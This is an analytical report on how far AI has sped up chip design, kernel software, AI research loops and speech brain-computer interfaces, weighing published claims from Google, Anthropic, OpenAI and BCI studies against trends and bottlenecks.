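One step in designing a chip is deciding where its components go. Engineers want short wires between components but have to avoid crowding too many wires into one area. Google's AlphaChip, introduced in 2020, learns to place components by reinforcement learning, with a score based on wire length, density and congestion. It first practises on other parts of chips, so it should improve with experience.

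Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. They also say AlphaChip's lead over human experts widened each time.

Other chip designers dispute how good AlphaChip is, arguing mainly that it looks impressive only against weak baselines. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the method, tested it on different designs and compared it with other programs, including commercial ones. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, repeated their criticism in a 2024 article. He also cited an unpublished internal Google study that he co-wrote, which compared AlphaChip with a stronger version of simulated annealing, an older method of searching for good layouts.

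Goldie and her co-authors, who developed AlphaChip, reply that Cheng and colleagues didn't test the real method. Their version wasn't pre-trained on earlier chips, which the developers consider AlphaChip's key advantage. In one of Google's own tests, AlphaChip produced a layout in 6 hours when pre-trained, but needed 48 hours to come close to it without pre-training. Cheng and colleagues also collected training data with 26 processes instead of 512, used 8 GPUs instead of 16, and stopped several training runs early. Their test chips used older manufacturing technology, in which wires get congested differently.

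Another dispute was whether AlphaChip benefited from a rough layout that other software had made beforehand. The developers removed that layout and found the total wire length hardly changed, going from 5,176 to 5,133 in their units.

The reply is convincing about the critics' experiment, but it doesn't establish that AlphaChip beats the best commercial software. In a blind comparison Google ran in May 2020, AlphaChip won 13 of 20 cases against one commercial program and lost 4, and it won 15 of 20 against another and lost 1. But licence terms prevent Google from publishing details, and the commercial programs have had six years to improve. Goldie and colleagues also point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, though they obviously have an interest too. *Nature*, which published the original paper, investigated the complaints and upheld the work in 2024.

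Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is probably the best evidence that it works, because the company has little reason to put inferior layouts into such expensive chips. But nobody has published how much faster or cheaper AlphaChip made a finished TPU. Google has used it to help design TPUs since 2020, so its effect is already part of the ordinary progress in AI hardware.

Google's newer system, AlphaEvolve, can work on many more kinds of problem because it writes code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, initial code and an evaluator, a program that scores the results. Language models then propose changes to the code. The system runs each new version, discards any that give wrong answers, and uses the best of the rest as starting points for further changes.

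Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports measured savings from an AI system of the same name. The system found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also sped up a kernel, a small program that tells a chip how to carry out one operation, by 23 percent. This kernel multiplies large tables of numbers during the training of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and the speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

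The difference between 23 percent and 1 percent is another example of Amdahl's law. It implies that this kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are small compared with normal progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, a 0.7 percent increase equals about two days of growth. A common estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, which would make the 1 percent saving in training time equal to about three days of progress. AlphaEvolve would have to find a great many improvements of this size to bring progress forward by two years.

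AlphaEvolve's contributions to chip design are harder to measure. In 2025 it simplified a TPU arithmetic circuit by removing unnecessary bits, although standard design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs and says that one circuit it designed was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it is now part of the silicon. It also took two days to find better rules for managing a chip's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, used it to get a severalfold speedup in simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon.

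These are the company's own claims, and they include no performance figure for a whole chip. They are stronger evidence that AI saves engineers time than that it has produced a much better processor.

### Can AI write the software for a new chip?

A new chip also needs kernels. Engineers have spent nearly two decades developing software for Nvidia's GPUs, and they have tuned the kernels for the most important operations by hand. A rival chip with better specifications may still run slower because nobody has done the same work for it, which is part of the reason newcomers find the hardware lottery so hard to win.

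AI could weaken Nvidia's advantage by doing the tuning quickly. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve cut the time to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. If that were also possible on an unfamiliar chip, a small company could offer good software soon after its first chips arrived. It could even start tuning before then by running the code on a simulation of the chip.

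The same tools also help established companies. AlphaEvolve sped up one GPU version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for transformers, by up to 32.5 percent. A newcomer would probably gain more, since it has more untuned code, but the established companies would keep improving while it tried to catch up.

AlphaEvolve's published speed-ups come from TPUs and GPUs, which already had mature software. The encryption project is closer to the problem of writing software for new hardware. It uses AlphaEvolve to adapt a method of computing on encrypted data to TPUs, which weren't designed for it. But it doesn't test whether AI can write good code for an unfamiliar chip. A direct test would give an AI the manual and a simulator for a chip it had never seen, and compare its code with what experienced engineers write in a few months.

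The unfamiliar chip will probably be harder, because language models learn programming from examples and a new chip has few of them. AlphaEvolve also needs to run thousands of candidates, which takes much longer on a slow simulator than on a real chip. Still, writing kernels is an unusually good task for AI, because software can check whether a kernel's output is correct and measure how fast it runs.

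### How long does a new chip take?

After engineers design and check a chip, they send the design to a factory, a step known as tape-out. The factory takes months to build the first chips, layer by layer. Engineers then test them, and if they find a serious fault, they have to correct the design and wait for another batch. Once the chips pass testing, the factory produces them in volume and operators install them in data centres. Software development can begin during the design stage, but some of it has to wait for working chips.

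The schedule below is illustrative. Its first three stages total the two to three years that Hooker gives for developing a chip, and the other durations are rough assumptions.

| Stage | Quick project (months) | Slow project (months) | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and checking | 14 | 20 | Propose circuits and layouts, find errors |
| First silicon | 4 | 6 | Very little |
| Testing and correction | 6 | 10 | Diagnose faults, avoid a second attempt |
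| Volume production | 6 | 9 | Help to raise the share of working chips |
| Remaining software | 0 | 6 | Write and tune kernels |
| Installation | 3 | 6 | Very little |
| Total | 33 | 57 | |

If work began in October 2026, the quick project would finish in July 2029 and the slow one in July 2031. If AI halved the design time, they would finish in December 2028 and September 2030. That would help the quick project a great deal, but the slow one would still miss the deadline.

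Even if design took no time, the quick project would still take 19 months. Two complete rounds of the chip-technology loop would then take 38 months and end in December 2029. So there is time for AI to improve one generation of chips, and perhaps for those chips to help design another, but not for the many rounds an explosive loop would require.

A determined company can beat this schedule. Google's first TPU took only 15 months, partly because Google was its own customer and the chip only had to run existing models. Trillium looks more typical. Its AlphaChip layouts went to the factory in October 2022, and Google announced the chip in May 2024, also 19 months later.

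*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that AI could explore thousands of possible chip designs in weeks, where a human team would need months or years. Designers now have to guess which AI models people will be running years later, and a shorter design stage would make that guess easier. The paper does not present a chip that demonstrates this. AI would also speed up only the exploration of designs, so manufacturing and testing would take as long as they do now.

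The best candidates for wide use by the end of 2029 are therefore chips that already exist. On this schedule, a company that has its first full-scale silicon now would need another 15 to 31 months, which means early 2028 to mid-2029. Most of the analog, optical and thermodynamic processors are at an earlier stage. AI can help them most with software and circuit design, but it can't speed up the aging that shows whether a memory cell stays accurate for years.

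### Memory, power and local opposition

Companies also need enough parts and electricity to use a new chip widely. Most AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make almost all of it. Demand from data centres contributed to a shortage of memory chips that began in late 2025 and continued into 2026. New memory factories take years to build, and a better processor design does little to relieve the shortage in the meantime. Designs that store a model's weights in memory on the processor itself, as Cerebras's wafers do, could be an exception.

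Cunningham and colleagues list power and capital among the limits on further growth in computing. They also cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years totalled $85 billion. AI can do little to settle a planning dispute. More efficient chips would let an existing data centre do more with the same electricity, but the operator would first have to buy and install them.

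AI currently leads to more chip production faster through the money it brings in than through robots. AI companies sell access to their models, or raise investment on the promise of future sales, and use the money to order more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback is clearly under way.

### Is the software loop strong enough?

The software loop avoids most of these delays, which makes it the most likely of the three to accelerate by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues, a team of nine economists, have tried to estimate its strength. In a simplified form, their condition for acceleration without any growth in staff or computing power is

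return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. The economists assume that both have been roughly tripling each year, which makes the return 1. They set the last term at 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and ECI scores. The middle term must then exceed about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

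Suppose, for example, that algorithms become three times as efficient, which is worth about 7 ECI points. The easy discoveries are now gone, so researchers need three times as much effort to keep improving algorithms at the same rate. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, compounded, 7 points supply almost that much. Progress accelerates if AI supplies more than three times the effort, and slows if it supplies less, unless the company hires more people or buys more chips.

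To estimate how much research effort AI now supplies, the economists compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster. More recently, staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency would multiply research effort by 1.9, not three.

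Anthropic's staff would have needed a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points to reach the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They also think it is getting stronger, because recent gains in AI have helped researchers much more than earlier ones did.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to tenfold a year. If the true figure were tenfold and research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be above it. But the economists think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold in either case. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

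### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own figures are more dramatic:

- Anthropic reports that the lines of code its average engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, an early version of its Mythos model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 had managed 50 percent.
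- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.
- An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces puts the median researcher's use of coding agents at about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

By these numbers, researchers use AI far more than they did, but only the test of research decisions comes close to measuring the quality of the work. More lines of code can mean more discoveries, or just longer programs. A share that grew 100-fold could have gone from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, or from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. Even if every extra line of code counted as research, an eightfold rise over 16 ECI points would be about 14 percent per point, just below the economists' main threshold.

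Outside surveys find smaller gains. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but such self-reports can be badly wrong. An earlier study by Becker and colleagues found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down.

Faster programming also has limited value if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. About 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. Large numbers of AI researchers might propose far more ideas than the company has chips to test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses ten years of data from four laboratories to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

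AI could also produce a temporary burst of progress, which could count as a step change if it were big enough. For example, if a kernel already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double its efficiency, and any further gains must come from other parts of the system. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear, with additional AI agents producing more repetition.

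*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more dramatic result. In its simulation, AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. A real economy can't grow infinitely, but the result shows how modest automation elsewhere could reinforce a very strong software loop. However, the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, and even if that were true now, the growth could take until 2032.

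The software loop may also depend more on the slower hardware loops than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case they describe, a better algorithm adds nothing until developers have enough computing power to use it. Even if AI discovered years' worth of better methods in a few months, developers would then still have to wait for the chips to benefit from them.

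## How much has machine learning improved brain-computer interfaces?

In 2021 the best brain implant for writing let a paralysed man produce about 18 words a minute. By 2026 a man who had lost intelligible speech was holding conversations at home through an implant at an average of 56 words a minute. When he repeated set sentences in a test, his system got more than 99 percent of the words right. Machine learning made this possible, but a good part of the improvement came from better electrode placement and changes in what users tried to do.

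### From brain to text

The man with the implant, known as T15, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his system. Surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in his speech motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. Each electrode picks up the activity of nearby neurons, and the equipment samples its voltage 30,000 times a second.

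Software then reduces the voltage from each electrode to two numbers every 20 milliseconds. One is the number of times the voltage crossed a threshold, which usually means a neuron fired. The other is the signal's power at the frequencies where firing shows up. With 256 electrodes, that makes 512 numbers per interval.

A neural network uses these numbers to estimate which speech sound T15 is attempting. Every 80 milliseconds, it gives a probability for each of the 39 sounds, or phonemes, of American English, and for silence. T15's speech is unintelligible, so nobody knows exactly when he attempted each sound, which makes the network harder to train. The training method therefore adds up the probabilities of all the possible timings that would give the right sequence of sounds, then adjusts the network's weights to raise the total.

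Finally, language models turn the sounds into words. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.5 to "bat the dog" and 0.4 to "pat the dog", while a language model gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, based on how likely each phrase is in English. Multiplying the two probabilities for each phrase gives 0.0005 for "bat" and 0.004 for "pat", so the system displays "pat", even though "bat" was slightly more likely based on the brain signal alone.

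Researchers measure the result by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the intended sentence

If somebody tries to say "Did you know him very well" and the screen shows "Did you know him well", one of six words is missing and the error rate is 17 percent. All words count equally, so losing "very" raises the error rate as much as losing "not" would.

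### The experiments since 2021

Before 2021, the fastest implants for writing let people type about 8 words a minute by moving a cursor over an on-screen keyboard, according to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*. Willett, Avansino and colleagues (2021), in *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, more than doubled that speed by having a man with a spinal cord injury attempt to write letters by hand. Cursor movements are mostly straight lines that differ only in direction, whereas each letter has its own rhythm of strokes and curves. The patterns of brain activity for letters were 72 percent further from their nearest neighbours than the patterns for straight lines were, which made letters easier to tell apart.

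Speech is potentially much faster than writing. A 2021 study by Moses and colleagues, which *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) summarises, decoded one person's attempted speech at 15 words a minute. It used a vocabulary of only 50 words and had an error rate of about 26 percent.

Two studies published on the same day in August 2023 went much further. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz et al., 2023) describes a device that let T12, a woman with ALS, use any of 125,000 words. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger, Littlejohn et al., 2023) describes a device used by a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke 18 years earlier. Its electrodes lay on the surface of the brain instead of penetrating it, and the main test used 1,024 words.

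Both systems still got about one word in four wrong. In Metzger and colleagues' test, 45 percent of the sentences came out perfectly, but others lost their meaning. For example, "Is she a friend of yours" became "I see afraid of yours".

Accuracy improved next. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes T15's first months with his implant. On the first day, after 30 minutes of training data, his error rate was 0.44 percent with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day it was 9.8 percent with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and it later settled at around 2.5 percent.

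In 2025 researchers turned to making the interfaces more natural. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that starts speaking in a synthetic voice about one second after it detects an attempt to speak. It reached 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. But its test sentences had each appeared about seven times in the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new sentences.

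In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues asked people to imagine speaking without trying to move, which is less tiring than attempted speech. Real-time decoding with a 50-word vocabulary had error rates of 14, 24 and 33 percent for three participants. For two of them, error rates with a 125,000-word vocabulary ranged from 26 to 54 percent. Inner speech is harder to decode than attempted speech because it produces a weaker version of the same brain activity. Inner speech also raises a privacy problem, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up some of it. Kunz and colleagues showed that users could lock and unlock the system with an imagined keyword.

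In a 2026 study, two people typed by attempting finger movements on a virtual keyboard. The faster reached 22 words a minute with an error rate of 1.6 percent (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Brain implant lets paralyzed patients type with their thoughts at near-able-bodied speeds*). Card and colleagues reported the same year that T15 had used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years, without researchers present, and had kept a full-time job.

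| Study | Participants | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, 2021 | 1 | 192 | Any spelling | 18 | 25.1%, or 3.4% with a language model added later |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 256, half of them useful | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 253, on the surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | 256 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
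| Typing, 2026 (faster user) | 2 | 384 | Any spelling | 22 | 1.6% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, aloud | 1 | 256 | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, silent | 1 | 256 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

The last two rows show that T15's best speed and best accuracy came from different ways of speaking. When he tried to speak aloud, he got more than 99 percent of words right at about 31 words a minute. At home he came to prefer mouthing words silently, which took less effort and was much faster but less accurate.

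His everyday results were weaker still. He rated 53 percent of his sentences at home as completely correct straight away, corrected another 13 percent himself, and rated 26 percent as mostly correct. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors were independent, the headline test's error rate of 0.8 percent would have made about 92 percent of them perfect. A 53 percent share implies an error rate of about 6 percent, several times the rate in that test. This is only a rough estimate, because errors cluster and his sentences varied in length.

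Still, 6 percent may be good enough for conversation, and T15's alternatives were far slower. He could type 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, or speak 6.8 words a minute with the help of interpreters who had learned to understand him.

Other groups are adding features that plain text leaves out, such as loudness and gesture. *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus* reports that T15's implant could also distinguish loud from normal speech with 94 percent accuracy, while the word error rate stayed at about 3 percent. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* describes people using a single surface implant to control an avatar's speech and gestures together.

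### Where the gains came from

The benefit of language models is the easiest to measure, because researchers can decode the same brain recordings with and without one. In the handwriting study, adding a language model afterwards cut the word error rate from 25.1 to 3.4 percent. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) cites a reduction of 35 percentage points reported by Moses and colleagues, and concludes that every high-performing speech implant depends heavily on knowledge of language.

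Willett and colleagues were more optimistic about their 2023 results. Their network got about 80 percent of phonemes right without a language model, which they took as a sign that good performance doesn't rely too much on one. Both views are reasonable. But if errors were independent, that accuracy would get only 41 percent of four-phoneme words right, so few people would want to use the system without a language model. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to do without one in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* and got 23.8 percent of characters wrong. The most common mistakes were misplaced boundaries between words.

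A language model can also make the decoder's mistakes harder to notice by turning them into fluent sentences. T15 rated one decoded sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as mostly correct, but a listener couldn't tell from it which part was wrong.

Using more electrodes also reduces errors. When Willett and colleagues retrained their decoder with different numbers of T12's electrodes, each doubling cut the word error rate by about 43 percent. But electrode counts in the main human studies have grown slowly, from 192 in 2021 to 384 in the 2026 typing study, or about 15 percent a year. At that pace, extra electrodes alone would take five or six years to cut errors by 43 percent.

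Better placement was a quicker way to increase the number of useful electrodes. T12 had 256 electrodes, but half were in part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long associated with speech production. Those electrodes carried almost no information about what she was trying to say. Surgeons put all of T15's electrodes further back, in and around the speech motor cortex, which doubled the number in a useful place without new hardware.

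These results allow a rough breakdown of the fall in the error rate from 23.8 percent for T12 to 2.5 percent for T15:

| Change | Word error rate afterwards | How researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| T12's original result | 23.8% | Measured in real time |
| Better language model | 17.4% | Same recordings, processed again |
| Training data recorded closer to the test | 11.8% | Same recordings, divided differently |
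| Twice as many useful electrodes | About 6.7% | Extrapolated from T12's electrodes |
| T15's actual result | 2.5% | Measured in real time |

The last step, from 6.7 to 2.5 percent, covers everything else, including better training methods and differences between the two people. T15 also spoke at half of T12's speed. The steps may overlap, and a gain for T12 might not be the same size for T15, so the breakdown is only a rough guide, but it suggests that no single improvement was responsible for the whole drop.

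The clearest evidence on machine learning comes from comparing T15's results in the 2024 and 2026 studies. His electrodes stayed the same and he spoke at about the same speed in the tests, but his error rate fell from 2.5 to 0.8 percent. By the second study, Card and colleagues had far more of his data and had replaced the recurrent neural network, which processes a signal one step at a time, with a transformer. They didn't formally test the two networks against each other, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

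T15 also controlled a cursor by attempting or imagining hand movements. Replacing its simple linear decoder with a small neural network cut his daily calibration time from 17 minutes to 9, with equal or better control. For someone who depends on the device every day, the time saved may matter more than another half a percentage point of accuracy.

T15's biggest gain in speed came from a change in how he tried to speak, not from machine learning. His rate at home rose from about 30 to over 50 words a minute when he switched from trying to vocalise to mouthing silently. The earlier moves from cursor to handwriting and from handwriting to speech also changed what the user attempted. Better decoders, particularly those using methods borrowed from speech recognition, made these changes practical.

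### Was it a jump?

The fastest implants went from about 8 words a minute in 2017 to 18 in 2021, an increase of about 22 percent a year. At that rate, they would have reached 29 words a minute by August 2023. Willett and colleagues' 62 words a minute was about four years ahead of that trend, and Metzger and colleagues' 78 was about five years ahead. Both are well over the two-year threshold for a jump, but a trend based on two points is a weak baseline.

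Speeds jumped in 2023, but no later study in the table is faster than the two from that year, and T15's 56 words a minute at home is slower than both. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so there is still plenty of room for improvement.

The 2024 study may have been a second jump, this time in accuracy. With a 50-word vocabulary, the error rate fell from 25.6 percent in 2021 to 9.1 percent in 2023, or by about 39 percent a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 5.6 percent a year later. T15's error rate in the 2024 study was 0.44 percent, about five years ahead of that trend. The test was short, but even the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 percent, would be almost three years ahead.

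But the trend compares different people. In the inner speech study, T12, T15 and another participant used the same kind of decoder, and the worst error rate was 2.4 times T15's, which was the best. The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* reports a similar gap in the typing study, where one participant reached 110 characters a minute and the other 47. If a typical user's error rate is 2.4 times T15's, his result was only one to three years early, and may not have been a jump at all.

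These studies have so few participants that they can show what is possible but not what a typical patient should expect. One success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate above 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Three successes in three attempts raise that minimum only to 37 percent. Even these figures are valid only for a random sample of patients, whereas researchers choose people who are likely to benefit and can take part for months or years. Card and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results will carry over to other people, electrode types or illnesses.

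Accuracy on set sentences can't improve much further. People who can speak normally get 1 to 2 percent of words wrong when they read a paragraph aloud (Card et al., 2024), and T15 now does slightly better than that in his best mode. Future progress will have to come in everyday accuracy, speed, and the number of people who can use an implant successfully.

The 2023 jump is still an example of AI helping neurotechnology advance suddenly. Neural networks and language models made much better use of an established type of electrode array. Novel processors played no apparent part. Card and colleagues trained T15's latest decoder in 24 to 36 hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming.

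### Reading language from outside the skull

A device that worked as well as the implants but didn't require surgery could reach far more people. The most common non-surgical method is EEG, but the skull blurs the signals of millions of neurons together before they reach the electrodes. No EEG system decodes free speech nearly as well as the implants.

The fastest EEG spellers detect which letter the user is looking at instead of decoding language. They show a panel of letters that flicker at different rates, and looking at one letter produces a matching rhythm in the visual part of the brain. These spellers can reach 60 characters, or about 12 words, a minute. But as Willett and colleagues noted in 2021, they occupy the user's eyes and usually don't let users set their own pace. Other EEG spellers typically reach 1 to 5 characters a minute. *Advances in neuroprostheses* still describes EEG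 language systems as limited in speed and practicality.

Neural networks can decode writing from EEG in simple cases. *Recent applications of EEG-based brain-computer-interface in the medical field* describes an experiment in which five people repeatedly wrote "Hello world!" on a tablet. A neural network recognised the characters with 77 to 97 percent accuracy when it had trained on the same person, but with 15 to 59 percent accuracy for somebody new. The phrase contains only eight different characters, and the participants moved their hands normally, which a paralysed user couldn't do.

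*EEG-to-Voice Decoding of Spoken and Imagined speech Using Non-Invasive EEG* (2025) reconstructs a voice from EEG, runs ordinary speech recognition on it and then corrects the text with a language model. The correction consistently lowers the error rate. The danger is that the weaker the brain signal, the more of the final text comes from the language model.

*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* explains how a decoder can appear to read the brain when it doesn't. Researchers often train a decoder to predict a language model's numerical description of each word in its context. These numbers change gradually as the text's topic changes, so a decoder that also receives each word's position in the recording can make a fair guess at them without using any brain activity. A good test should therefore include a comparison with scrambled brain data. Metzger and colleagues made this comparison,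 and their implant's results were far better with the real data.

In its briefing, Policy Horizons Canada expects that commercially viable, non-surgical thought-to-text products could appear within about ten years. That would therefore require much better sensors or a method that doesn't yet exist. Better language models can fill gaps in a noisy signal, but they can't determine which of two equally plausible sentences a person had in mind.

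### Processors inside implants

T15's system still needs a lot of development. Wires run from his electrodes through the skin to connectors fixed to his skull. His carers spend about 20 minutes each day connecting the equipment, and the signals go to four computers on a wheeled cart, which he can't take out of the house. A fully implanted, wireless device would remove most of these problems, but it would have to handle a lot of data with very little power.

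Suppose an implant has 1,024 channels and takes 20,000 samples a second from each, with 10 bits per sample. The raw data rate is

1,024 × 20,000 × 10 = 204.8 million bits per second

If a radio needed one nanojoule to send each bit, it would use about 205 milliwatts. That is little power for a phone, but an implant turns nearly all its power into heat, and its designers can let the surrounding tissue warm by only a degree or two. This generally limits a small device to tens of milliwatts in total.

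The solution is to process the signal before sending it. The table applies the steps in T15's decoder to the 1,024-channel implant, with 8 bits per processed number and the same assumed radio.

| What the implant sends | Bits per second | Radio power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw voltages | 204.8 million | 205 milliwatts |
| Two features per channel, every 20 milliseconds | 819,000 | 0.8 milliwatts |
| Phoneme probabilities, every 80 milliseconds | 4,100 | 0.004 milliwatts |

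Calculating the two features on the implant cuts the data 250-fold and takes only filtering, counting and averaging. The radio then uses less than a milliwatt, so running the neural network on the implant as well would save little energy. Running it there makes sense mainly if the result has to stay in the body, as it would for the Geneva project's spinal stimulation.

The network is small enough that this might be feasible. The dimensions that Card and colleagues give imply that T15's earlier recurrent decoder had roughly 32 million weights. Running it 12.5 times a second takes about 0.8 billion operations a second. A chip performing one trillion operations per second per watt, less than a quarter of the best efficiency of IBM and Micron's analog prototype, would need 0.8 milliwatts for the arithmetic. The cursor decoder has only about 86,000 weights.

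Moving the weights is the harder part. If each weight takes one byte, an ordinary processor would have to fetch about 400 megabytes a second from memory to run the speech decoder. Neuromorphic and in-memory chips avoid this, and the decoder, unlike most models, is about the right size for them. IBM and Micron's prototype has room for 24 million weights, and three of Intel's Loihi 2 chips could hold the whole network at the density that Abreu and colleagues achieved. These estimates are based only on the network's size, and neither chip has everything else an implant needs.

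The decoder also has to adapt because brain signals drift from day to day. Card and colleagues' software keeps adjusting the network while T15 uses it. Analog flash memory is poorly suited to this because it is slow to rewrite. One possible compromise is to keep most of the weights fixed and store the small part that adapts each day in ordinary memory.

Language models would probably stay outside the body in any case, where a phone or laptop could run them without heating the brain. After T15 finishes a sentence, his system typically takes 1.8 seconds to produce the final text, and the language models account for about 1.6 seconds of that. Khanday and colleagues want to remove external language models partly to save this time and memory, but their error rate shows how much less accurate decoding would currently be without them.

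Better implant chips would therefore help most by making room for more electrodes and removing the wires. If the trend Willett and colleagues found held, going from 256 to 1,024 well-placed electrodes would cut errors by about two thirds. T15's error rate for silent speech would drop from 3.5 to 1.1 percent, so he could speak at his faster pace with nearly the accuracy he now gets only by slowing down. Willett and colleagues caution that they don't know how far the trend continues, and their data stopped at 128 electrodes.

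## Could brain interfaces make healthy people much more capable by 2029?

The best speech implants partly restore speech to people who lost it through illness or injury. Some companies that build or fund brain interfaces also want to make healthy people more capable, mainly by connecting them more closely to AI.

### What the companies promise

Describing the long-term purpose of the implant company Neuralink in 2018, co-founder Elon Musk said he wanted "a high-bandwidth interface to the brain" so that people could live in symbiosis with AI, because he considered fingers too slow a way to communicate (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). Neuralink plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, partly so that they can communicate with chatbots faster than they could by speaking, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою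 технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was backing Merge Labs, a new company whose mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. OpenAI similarly hopes for broad use, and expects brain-computer interfaces to give "anyone" a natural way to interact with AI. It plans to supply the company with AI models for research, and expects AI to work out what users intend from weak and noisy signals. Reports put the whole funding round at $250 million or $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026).

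OpenAI's announcement includes no target speed or date for the interface. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. According to Inc. Russia, he wrote in a 2017 blog post that people and machines could merge some time between 2025 and 2075.

The two-year threshold for a jump doesn't work well here. Healthy people's typing and speaking speeds hardly improve from year to year, so almost any gain would count as decades of progress. A better test is whether a healthy person could do valuable work much faster with an interface than with a keyboard, a microphone and a screen.

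### How fast are the best interfaces?

Researchers often measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and each doubling of the options adds another bit. The usual formula is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of targets on the screen. In the formula, one target counts as a delete key, which leaves N − 1 that carry information. Incorrect selections are subtracted because the user would need a correct selection to delete each one.

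Suppose a user makes 50 correct and 2 incorrect selections in a minute on a 35-by-35 grid, which has 1,225 targets. Each selection counts as log₂(1,224), or about 10.26 bits. The net 48 selections come to 492 bits, or 8.2 bits per second.

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* summarises the figures that Neuralink published in January 2026. Able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. If these company-reported figures are right, the best implants are about as good as a mouse.

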